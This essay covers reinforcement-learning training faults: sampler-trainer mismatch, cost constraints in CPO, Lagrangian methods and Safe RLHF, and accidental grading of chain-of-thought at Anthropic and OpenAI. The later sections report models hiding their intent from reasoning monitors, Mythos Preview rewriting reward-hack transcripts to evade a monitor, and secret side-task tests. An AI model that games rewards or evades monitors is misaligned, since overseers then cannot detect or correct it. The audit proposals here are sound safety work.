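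### Whether the mismatch causes collapse

A small mismatch can do lasting harm because it biases the updates in a consistent direction. If every token at some point in a response has the same advantage A, the updates should cancel on average. Li and colleagues, building on work by Marek and Ryabinin, show that on the sampler's text they instead average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=-A\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

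A positive advantage moves the trainer's distribution toward the sampler's, and a negative one moves it away. Negative advantages are common after the policy has made an error.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) began to suspect a mismatch between the sampling and training engines after four GRPO runs on a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed. Some of these runs made only one update per batch, so neither repeated updates nor the clip could explain the collapse.

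*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides better evidence. It introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained on mathematics using a simple algorithm without clipping, and only the sampling engine differed between runs. The validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact.

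A second comparison used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When the trainer recomputed the denominators for vLLM's samples, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, yet the KL estimates based on the ratio stayed nearly flat. Using vLLM's own probabilities made the mismatch visible in these estimates, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The trainer was improving its own version of the policy, and some of the improvement did not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a smaller test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

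In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the number format. They selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one library and 84% in another before collapsing. The best method of correcting for the mismatch in BF16 reached 95%, and switching both engines to FP16 gave 99%. FP16 also reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24.

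*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the mismatch depends on where training has moved the weights and that smaller updates suppress it, and so disputes that the mismatch is just static rounding noise. This fits Qi and colleagues' observation that the mismatch grew before every collapse. Li and colleagues found a constant numerical discrepancy, but their runs were short and chosen to avoid collapse. Rounding probably starts the mismatch, and training can then make it worse, so a measurement from the first few steps is a poor guide to its size at step 1,000.

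All of these experiments measure reward and stability. None tests whether a limit on the KL divergence held.

### Corrections and matched engines

*Importance correction* multiplies each token's gradient by π_old/μ, which gives the right average over next tokens, but a few tokens have very large ratios. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an error bound for a trained mixture-of-experts model that is more than twenty times larger with the exact correction than the corresponding bound without correction. To limit the effect of these tokens, Yao and colleagues cap the ratio, a method called *truncated importance sampling*. Ma and colleagues use a cap of 2.

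A fixed cap on the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's mainly affects tokens the policy is unsure about. Yu and colleagues show that if the trainer's log-odds for a token are higher than the sampler's by ε, the ratio is p + (1 − p)e^ε, where p is the trainer's probability. With ε = 1, the ratio is 1.86 at p = 0.5 but only 1.02 at p = 0.99. Their cap tightens as p rises, and it gave the best average score on all three models they tested.

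Weighting each token separately does not correct the distribution of the text before it. Weighting whole responses does, but the weights vary so much that learning is slow. In the VeXact experiments, the method that came closest to the zero-mismatch run capped the token weights and discarded responses whose total mismatch was too large. Finding good thresholds was largely trial and error without the exact engine for comparison.

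Qi and colleagues' formula for the capped version weights only the reward term, as GRPO's correction for stale samples does. A KL penalty added to that loss therefore needs its own weight.

Ma and colleagues propose *routing replay*, which records the experts the sampler used and makes the trainer use them too. This halved the KL divergence between the engines, to 0.00075 nats per token. In one setting, GRPO collapsed at step 60 and GRPO with capped weights at step 105, while GRPO with replay was still stable when the experiment ended at step 180. The best average score with replay was 71.8, compared with 66.2 for capped weights. Using both gave 70.1, which is lower than replay alone.

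Replay also changes the meaning of log π. After a few updates, the current routers might choose different experts, but the trainer still scores the token with the recorded ones. The probability used in the ratio and the KL penalty then comes from a combination of new weights and old routes that no one will deploy. *PR2* (2026) warns that replay may keep gradients from reaching experts that would become active after router updates, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyzes the resulting bias in the gradient.

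| Remedy | Reported cost | What it restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped token weights | One more forward pass, about a quarter of the trainer's compute | Next-token averages, except where the cap applies | Wrong distribution of earlier text; trainer and deployed model still differ |
| Whole-response weights, dropping extreme responses | The same pass, and slower learning | Averages over the responses kept | Lost data; trainer and deployed model still differ |
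| FP16 in both engines | No loss of speed | Most of the numerical agreement | Stale weights; possible overflow in very large models |
| Bit-identical engines | 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short responses | Exact agreement at equal weights | Stale weights |
| Routing replay | About 3% more time | The sampler's choice of experts | Ordinary rounding; no effect on models without experts |

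When training includes a stated constraint, matching the engines is better than importance correction because it makes μ and π the same distribution, so the formula has only one meaning. Importance correction fixes the gradient but leaves μ and π different, so the constraint could still refer to either. If only reward matters, the choice may make little difference. Thinking Machines' runs with importance weights and with identical engines both trained smoothly, while the uncorrected run collapsed.

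### The log line

The most useful measurement is the mean per-token value of log μ − log π, where the sampler records log μ and the trainer computes log π before its first update on the batch. In Thinking Machines' corrected run, this mean stayed around 0.001, and with identical engines it was exactly 0. When outputs change after a speedup, Verma recommends comparing the sampler with a BF16 version and counting changed expert choices.

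The log should also include the maximum gap and the share of tokens whose probabilities differ between the two engines by more than a factor of 2. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs that collapsed, this share rose above 10%, while with replay it stayed below 0.01%.

The *effective sample size* is the fraction of the batch that still counts after importance weighting. It is 1 when all the importance weights are equal. In Li and colleagues' runs with stale weights, training with capped importance weights began to go wrong at the step where this fraction fell below one half, although the mean gap was only 0.15 nats per token. In the training framework Swift, setting `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true` logs such measurements without changing the training, according to its *Training Inference Mismatch* page.

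These numbers don't reveal a wrong temperature if both engines report unadjusted probabilities, because the reports then agree. Comparing the average of −log π over the sampled tokens with the average entropy of the trainer's next-token distributions provides a separate check. The two should match if the tokens came from π. In the example with a temperature of 0.7, the average of −log π is 0.197 and the average entropy is 0.325.

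For a healthy BF16 run with responses of about 4,000 tokens, the line might read as follows, with invented figures:

`step 120 | log μ − log π: mean 0.0010, max 0.94, response sum 4.1 | ratio beyond 2×: 0.008% | effective sample 0.998 | −log π 0.31, entropy 0.31 | sampler lag 0 updates`

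## Limits on expected cost in safe reinforcement learning

A KL penalty makes drift expensive but sets no maximum. *Constrained reinforcement learning* puts a maximum into the objective itself. Besides the reward r_t, the environment reports a *cost* c_t at every step, such as 1 when a robot enters a hazard and 0 otherwise. Training should then solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d,$$

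where the sums run over one episode and d is the limit.

The case for a limit over a fixed penalty is that nobody can tell before training which penalty weight will give the desired level of safety, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalty weights. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

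### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the best policy close to the current one, π_k, that still meets the limit. Measuring a candidate's cost directly would require new episodes, so CPO predicts it from the current policy's episodes:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d.$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and the cost advantage A_C measures how much more future cost an action brings than the current policy's average action. The prediction ignores the fact that a new policy also reaches new situations. Each update has four steps:

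1. The program runs the current policy and estimates its cost, the gradient g of the reward and the gradient b of the cost.
2. It replaces the predicted cost with a straight line and the KL divergence with a quadratic, ½ΔᵀHΔ. It then finds the parameter change Δ that maximizes gᵀΔ while keeping J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀΔ at or below zero and the quadratic at or below δ.
3. A line search shrinks the step until sample estimates of the original conditions hold.
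4. If no step in the allowed region satisfies the linearized limit, the program ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.

Even without the straight line in step 2, the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any situation. At their settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600·ε_C. An ε_C of only 0.01 would permit an excess of 56, while the limits in their experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. This is a worst case, and the measured costs stayed near the limit, but the theorem is too loose to certify a run.

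In most of these experiments, CPO constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This added safety margin made up for nearly all of the approximation error.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the *multiplier*. The program updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and then updates the multiplier:

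$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

With a limit of 25 and α = 0.01, λ rises by 0.1 per update while the cost is 35, and it falls when the cost is below the limit.

Achiam and colleagues note that only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to satisfy the limit. In their comparison, the four-legged robot roughly stayed within the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then spiked before the multiplier λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could sharply reduce their reward. The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, gives a similar warning about the learning rate α.

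Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute violations of the cost limit to oscillation and overshoot. The standard update for the Lagrange multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess cost. They add terms for the current excess and its rate of change, which reduce the oscillation and overshoot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating any Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter.

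Adding up the multiplier updates shows what they control:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\le\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\alpha K}.$$

If λ rises from 0 to 2 over 1,000 updates with α = 0.01, the average excess over the run is at most 0.2. But a run whose cost alternates between 5 and 45 also averages 25, and the team might release a checkpoint with a cost of 45. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the *cost rate*, which is total cost divided by total training steps, and acknowledge that it has the same weakness. A low cost rate is good evidence about harm during training, but it doesn't establish that the final policy meets the limit.

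### Discounted limits and undiscounted episodes

The formula at the start of this section adds up costs without discounting, and Ray and colleagues evaluated policies that way, but the algorithms usually discount future costs when estimating them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe this difference in the implementations they tested.

If an agent incurs a cost of 1 on each of 1,000 steps, the total is 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 100. The size of the gap depends on when the costs occur:

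| Steps with a cost of 1 | Undiscounted total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A random quarter | 250 | 25 |
| The last 500 | 500 | 0.65 |
| The first 25 | 25 | 22.2 |

Code that compares the discounted total with d = 25 would therefore accept the second policy, at ten times the stated limit, and the third, at twenty times.

Rescaling the limit helps only partly. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) converts a per-step bound into a discounted one by dividing by 1 − γ, and *TRC* (2023) writes CPO's limit the same way. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which becomes 2.5 when γ = 0.99. This conversion is right when costs are spread evenly over the episode. However, the policy that violates on the last 500 steps still passes, and the one that violates only on the first 25 fails even though it meets the stated limit exactly.

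Setting γ to 1 would remove the discount but make CPO's worst-case bound infinite. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) instead limits the average cost per step and proves a separate bound for that case.

Lagrangian code can also compensate for discounting by updating the multiplier from the undiscounted cost totals of finished episodes. The multiplier then keeps rising while the undiscounted total is over the limit, even though the policy's gradient still gives late costs too little weight. An auditor should therefore check whether the multiplier update uses the discounted or undiscounted total.

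### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Simulators often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task could continue. The code trains its estimate of future cost, V_C, toward a target of

$$c_t+\gamma\,m\,V_C(s_{t+1}),$$

where m is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. Setting m to 0 at a time limit teaches the estimate that no cost can follow. For an agent that incurs a cost of 1 per step, the remaining discounted cost ten steps before the cutoff would be 9.6 under this rule. If the task really continues, it is 100.

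*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this a common mistake in tasks that have no natural time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that keeping m at 1 significantly improved results on some simulated walking tasks, and that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it. Those results concern reward, but implementations usually use the same flag to estimate cost.

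Setting m = 0 at the cutoff is correct if the stated limit covers exactly 1,000 steps. The estimate then needs the remaining time as an input, because the expected future cost from the same position is lower at step 990 than at step 10. If the deployed robot will keep running past the cutoff, m should stay at 1.

### Errors in the scale of the cost gradient

CPO uses the estimated cost gradient to decide how far to move, so the gradient's scale matters. Achiam and colleagues found that, on the more complex robots, one way of estimating cost advantages greatly overstated the gradient, which led to unsafe steps. Suppose a policy has a cost of 30 against a limit of 25. If the estimated gradient is five times too large, CPO calculates that a step one fifth of the necessary size is enough, and the cost falls only to about 29.

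Normalization can cause the same error. Dividing cost advantages by a standard deviation of 0.2 multiplies the gradient by five. Subtracting their mean, as *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) does for both reward and cost, should be nearly harmless. The FSRL library's version of PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier normalizes advantages by default. A scale error matters less there than in CPO because the multiplier keeps adjusting until the measured cost meets the limit, so the error mainly changes how quickly that happens. Stooke and colleagues offer a method that makes tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost.

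### Which methods met their limits

In 2017, CPO enforced limits better than the Lagrangian method. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found the opposite on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. They used 18 tasks, three random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table gives reward and excess cost relative to PPO without a limit.

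| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2019) attributes CPO's failure to satisfy the constraints to its approximation errors, and infers that these mattered more on the benchmark's harder tasks. Achiam co-wrote both this paper and the original CPO paper, so unfamiliarity with CPO is an unlikely explanation. However, the 2019 version left out the learned safety margin, so the result is weaker evidence against CPO as first published.

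Recent benchmarks don't support a fixed ranking of CPO and Lagrangian methods. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had average costs of 22 to 54 on five circle, push and goal tasks, while CPO's were about 1 to 13. But CPO's average reward was negative on four of the five, so its costs were probably low because it failed to do the tasks. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian methods' costs stayed above the limit, and CPO's were close to or above it.

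Tetteh and Fleming evaluated finished policies on 100 new episodes per training run, again with a cost limit of 25. On the task PointGoal1, four methods had mean costs of 47 to 55. CPO had a mean cost of 19, but its reward was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods. These numbers may partly reflect another mismatch. A constraint on a stochastic policy applies to the actions it samples, but the evaluation always used the policy's mean action.

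*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a method that violated the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two tasks, with rewards close to the best baseline's. On a third task, the method kept the violation rate low partly by giving up reward.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a language model. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labeled each one safe or unsafe. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

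The paper first states that the cost of *every* response must be at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, it then limits the average cost instead. That limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the others. An average of −3 leaves a margin but still permits harmful responses, for example if 90% of responses score −5 and 10% score +15.

The multiplier follows a moving average of the cost model's scores, so it reacts late to a sudden change. Its update rule also differs from the standard one, in that ln λ changes by αλ times the excess. At α = 0.04 and a constant excess of 1, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 takes about 225 updates, compared with 23 under the standard rule. A multiplier that has shrunk during a safe period therefore recovers slowly.

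The multiplier affects the KL penalty too. The code adds half of the penalty to the cost and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which gives

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

In raw reward units, the effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2. It equals the stated β of 0.1 only when λ = 1, and it rises to 0.2 when λ = 3.

The printed loss also appears to clip the cost in the wrong direction. PPO takes a minimum that suits a quantity training maximizes, but the loss uses the same minimum for a cost that training minimizes. The paper's clipping range is 0.9 to 1.1. If a token has a cost advantage of +1 and its probability ratio has risen to 1.5, the minimum is the constant 1.1, so there is no gradient to make the harmful token less likely. If the ratio has already fallen to 0.5, the gradient keeps lowering it. Code that combines the reward and cost advantages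 before clipping avoids this problem, so a reader has to check the code to know which rule a run followed. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same split KL penalty, moving average and division by 1 + λ for models that handle images as well as text.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. In a separate comparison, Safe RLHF did better than seven fixed penalty weights. But each round also added new preference data, and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the multiplier cannot be credited with the whole drop in harmful responses.

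The harm rate is also only indirect evidence that the cost limit held. The cost model classified safety correctly about 96% of the time in the first round and 85% to 86% in later rounds, so its average score can satisfy the limit while people still judge some responses harmful. Training sampled text at a temperature of 1.2 with a penalty on repetition, while the paper's plots of cost on evaluation prompts used the most probable token at each step, so the average costs in training and in the plots describe different distributions of responses.

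### What a limit on the average promises

A defender of these methods can reply that the constraint limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, so code that produces it has enforced the constraint correctly, and anyone who objects to the ten bad episodes is objecting to the constraint itself.

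This reply holds for the spread of costs across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst 10% of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit on three navigation tasks, but that alone doesn't show a fault in the code. The reply doesn't justify mean costs of 47 to 55 against a limit of 25. It also doesn't justify using a discounted total or an average over training, because the formula limits the undiscounted cost of one policy. For Safe RLHF, the reply applies to the second formula but not to the first, which covered every response. Dai and colleagues disclose that they replaced the first formula with the second, so the change is an approximation and not a bug.

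Teams that want more than a limit on average cost can specify a different constraint. Ray and colleagues list limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average cost of the worst outcomes, and on the expected cost in each state. For language models, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes the "expected safety constraint" from the safety of each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a probabilistic guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, that the trained model meets its limit.

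A stricter constraint can be much harder to satisfy. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints, and reward collapsed before the worst 10% of episodes came within the cost limit. On two simulated running and hopping tasks, several methods met the limit for those episodes without losing the reward, including ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower internal limit.

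## Rules about what the reward may depend on

Some safety constraints forbid the reward from depending on certain information, rather than limiting a quantity. The main example concerns the *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep this text from influencing the reward, so that the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good.

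### The rule as an invariance

Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning, and y everything else the model produces, including its tool calls and final answer. The reward R obeys the rule if changing only the reasoning never changes it:

$$R(x,z,y)=R(x,z',y)\quad\text{for all }x,\,y,\,z,\,z'.$$

The comparison holds y fixed because reasoning is supposed to affect the reward indirectly, by leading to better answers. The rule excludes only a direct effect, where two responses with identical actions and answers earn different rewards because their reasoning differs.

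Suppose four responses to a coding task all pass the tests with the same cheat, and two of them admit it in their reasoning. A grader that receives only the code gives all four a reward of 1, so every advantage under GRPO is zero. A grader that also receives the reasoning might give the two that admit the cheat a reward of 0. Those two then have advantages of −1 and the other two have +1, so the update teaches the model to cheat without admitting it.

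Normalization can give a small leak the same effect as a large one. If the grader deducts only 0.01 for an admission, the standard deviation in this group is 0.005, and the advantages are still −1 and +1.

A strict reading of the formula also forbids some ordinary reward terms. A penalty on total length depends on how long the reasoning is, and a KL penalty in the reward depends on every reasoning token. A team can allow these terms by applying the rule only to the task reward, but its specification must then list the exceptions.

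### Why developers want the rule

A second model can monitor the reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. In 2025, OpenAI tested such a monitor on an agent that had to make a program's unit tests pass. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, much better than one that received only the agent's actions and outputs. When OpenAI penalized the reasoning that the monitor flagged, most of the cheating continued, but the agent hid its intent.

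Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related test of a monitor that searches training transcripts for *reward hacks*, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, trying to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught all of them often enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for a severe rating. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, Mythos Preview brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. A reward that penalizes suspicious reasoning could give a model similar feedback over far more attempts.

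Even without such pressure, Anthropic does not regard a model's reasoning as a complete record, because models often leave out important information. Anthropic relies on the weaker claim that if a model never mentions a topic in its reasoning, it is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it.

### The errors at Anthropic

According to the April report, a technical error let reward code receive Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The faulty *environments*, which combine tasks with the code that runs and scores them, covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are trained to score responses. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

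Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for reward hacks and for rewards that did not match the prompt. A reward function can pass both checks and still receive text it should not.

Anthropic discloses a second exception to its policy of not training against the reasoning. It used filters with access to the reasoning on some supervised fine-tuning data taken from earlier models' transcripts. This filtering involves no reward, so it does not break the invariance, but it does select which reasoning the new model learns to imitate. Some of the earlier models also had an incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. A new model can therefore pick up the habits the rule is meant to prevent, even if its own training run follows the rule exactly.

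The critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In the other, Opus 4's reasoning was open to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. The Opus 4 case was closer to an undocumented choice than a bug, because there was no clear rule for the code to violate.

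Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it calls this wild speculation.

The exposure continued in later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates it at between 0.2% and 5.1% of episodes for six models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* and notes that they are lower bounds. The estimate for Mythos Preview is now 5.1%, perhaps because it counts only leaked episodes that the trainer used. Anthropic also admits that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone before it found more.

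The August report also describes a mask error in safety training. One dataset was meant to teach the model to report its own misbehavior, using transcripts in which developers had written misbehavior into its earlier turns. As Mowshowitz quotes the report, a bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to report it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before that dataset for the final model, which became Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

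### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI found a similar fault in its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that some of OpenAI's graders, which are language models that score transcripts, could read the reasoning of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built an automatic system to detect such exposure and scanned its past training runs.

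Redwood Research's critique of Anthropic had praised OpenAI for seemingly preventing this, and noted that OpenAI's models readily describe their intent to misbehave. That openness was weak evidence that the code obeyed the rule, because a small leak may not visibly change the reasoning. Confirming that the code obeys the rule requires checking what the reward code receives.

### Reading a sample of reward inputs

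The simplest check that Redwood Research proposes is to read the exact input to the reward function or reward model for 100 random episodes. If a fraction p of all episodes leak, the probability that n random episodes include at least one leak is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this formula to the reported rates. It assumes that the person reading the inputs recognizes every leak.

| Case | Share of episodes | Chance of a leak among 100 | Episodes for a 95% chance |
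|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April figure | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August figure | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,109 |
| Opus 4.6, August figure | 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error when it first occurred, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, should have taken a few person-hours. That would be right if the error affected 8% of episodes, the rate Redwood Research later gives for all three models. But the April report gives 8% only for Mythos Preview. The August estimate for Opus 4.6 is 0.2%, and at that rate a check of 100 random episodes would have missed the error about four times in five.

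If all 100 episodes are clean, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. The reader also must know that reasoning should not be there, which may not have been clear to everyone at Anthropic.

Sampling by environment works much better than random sampling for rare leaks, because the fault is usually in an environment's code and affects many or all of its episodes. Random sampling draws mostly from the environments that produce the most episodes. Suppose a run has 1,000 environments, and one of them leaks in every episode but supplies only 0.01% of the run's episodes. Reading one episode from each environment takes 1,000 episodes and is certain to include the leak, while random sampling needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance. If the environment leaks in only half its episodes, reading five from each environment gives a 97% chance of including a leak.

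The same reasoning applies to stages of training. If a fault causes leaks in 0.01% of episodes, and all of them occur in the last 1% of the run, the leak rate there is 1%, and checking about 300 episodes from that stage gives a 95% chance of finding one. Redwood Research suggests auditing the end of training more closely anyway, because that stage may have more influence on the finished model.

Before the first training run, a team may not have a representative sample of episodes, but it can run each environment once and inspect what the reward code receives. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

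### Altering the reasoning

Redwood Research's other check tests the invariance directly and can run automatically on many episodes. A program replaces the reasoning in a saved episode, leaves the prompt, tool calls, tool results and final answer unchanged, and runs the reward code on both versions. If the reward differs by more than the grader's normal variation, it depends on the reasoning.

The replacement reasoning should be text that would probably change the score if the grader received it. A light paraphrase might get the same score even if the grader received it. An admission of cheating, a confident claim that the answer is correct, or reasoning copied from an unrelated task is more likely to reveal a leak. The program should also try removing the reasoning altogether.

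When unit tests determine the reward, a single repeatable difference proves a violation. Model graders are harder to test because they may score the same text differently each time. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, detecting an average shift of 0.1 points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,600 gradings of each version.

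In its review of the OpenAI incident, Redwood Research imagines a grader whose score moves by one point in 1% of cases. If the score always moves in the same direction, the average shift is 0.01 points, and detecting it would take about 157,000 gradings of each version. Running the grader at temperature 0, with kernels that give the same result at every batch size, would remove most of the noise in the scores.

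A team can avoid the statistics by putting a unique string in the reasoning and searching for it in everything the reward code receives. This finds a leak even if the grader ignored the reasoning in that episode. It won't find reasoning that has been turned into something else, such as a summary or a word count, so the team still needs to compare rewards. Both tests have to run the production reward code, because a separate test version may assemble the transcript differently.

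### Whether the exposure did harm

The main evidence of harm at Anthropic comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interpreted this as a modest but notable gain in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

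The SHADE-Arena comparison does not isolate the effect of the leak, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. On a second secret-task test, which Anthropic considers closer to its internal use, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below Opus, depending on the setting. Replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on mathematics problems, which is good evidence that it was not hiding information in the exact wording. But a paraphrase test can't show whether a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

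Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents are not the main cause. The models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and output and sometimes reason in the output, so training on outputs also shapes their reasoning. Greenblatt also expects training against the reasoning to change what a model writes down more than how much it can work out silently. If so, monitoring would remain more useful on tasks that require long reasoning.

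For OpenAI's models, the evidence against serious harm is better. According to Redwood Research, giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can use the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure was unaffected, but it did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

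Redwood Research concludes that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely but does not rule out a narrow one. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That is 0.0015% of all episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. (The review's figure is ten times larger because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its average monitoring score.

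OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out a small effect of the reasoning on the grades. A grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it and had slightly different prompts. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. Even that small effect could matter in a large run. In the ten-trillion-token run that Redwood Research assumes, 1% of the affected 1.5% is still 1.5 billion tokens.

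OpenAI also reported experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and various properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the tested properties, but notes that rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently. It estimates a chance of about 3% that the exposure taught the models to suppress such admissions. In that case, their reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress, but researchers would have lost evidence that the models had bad goals.

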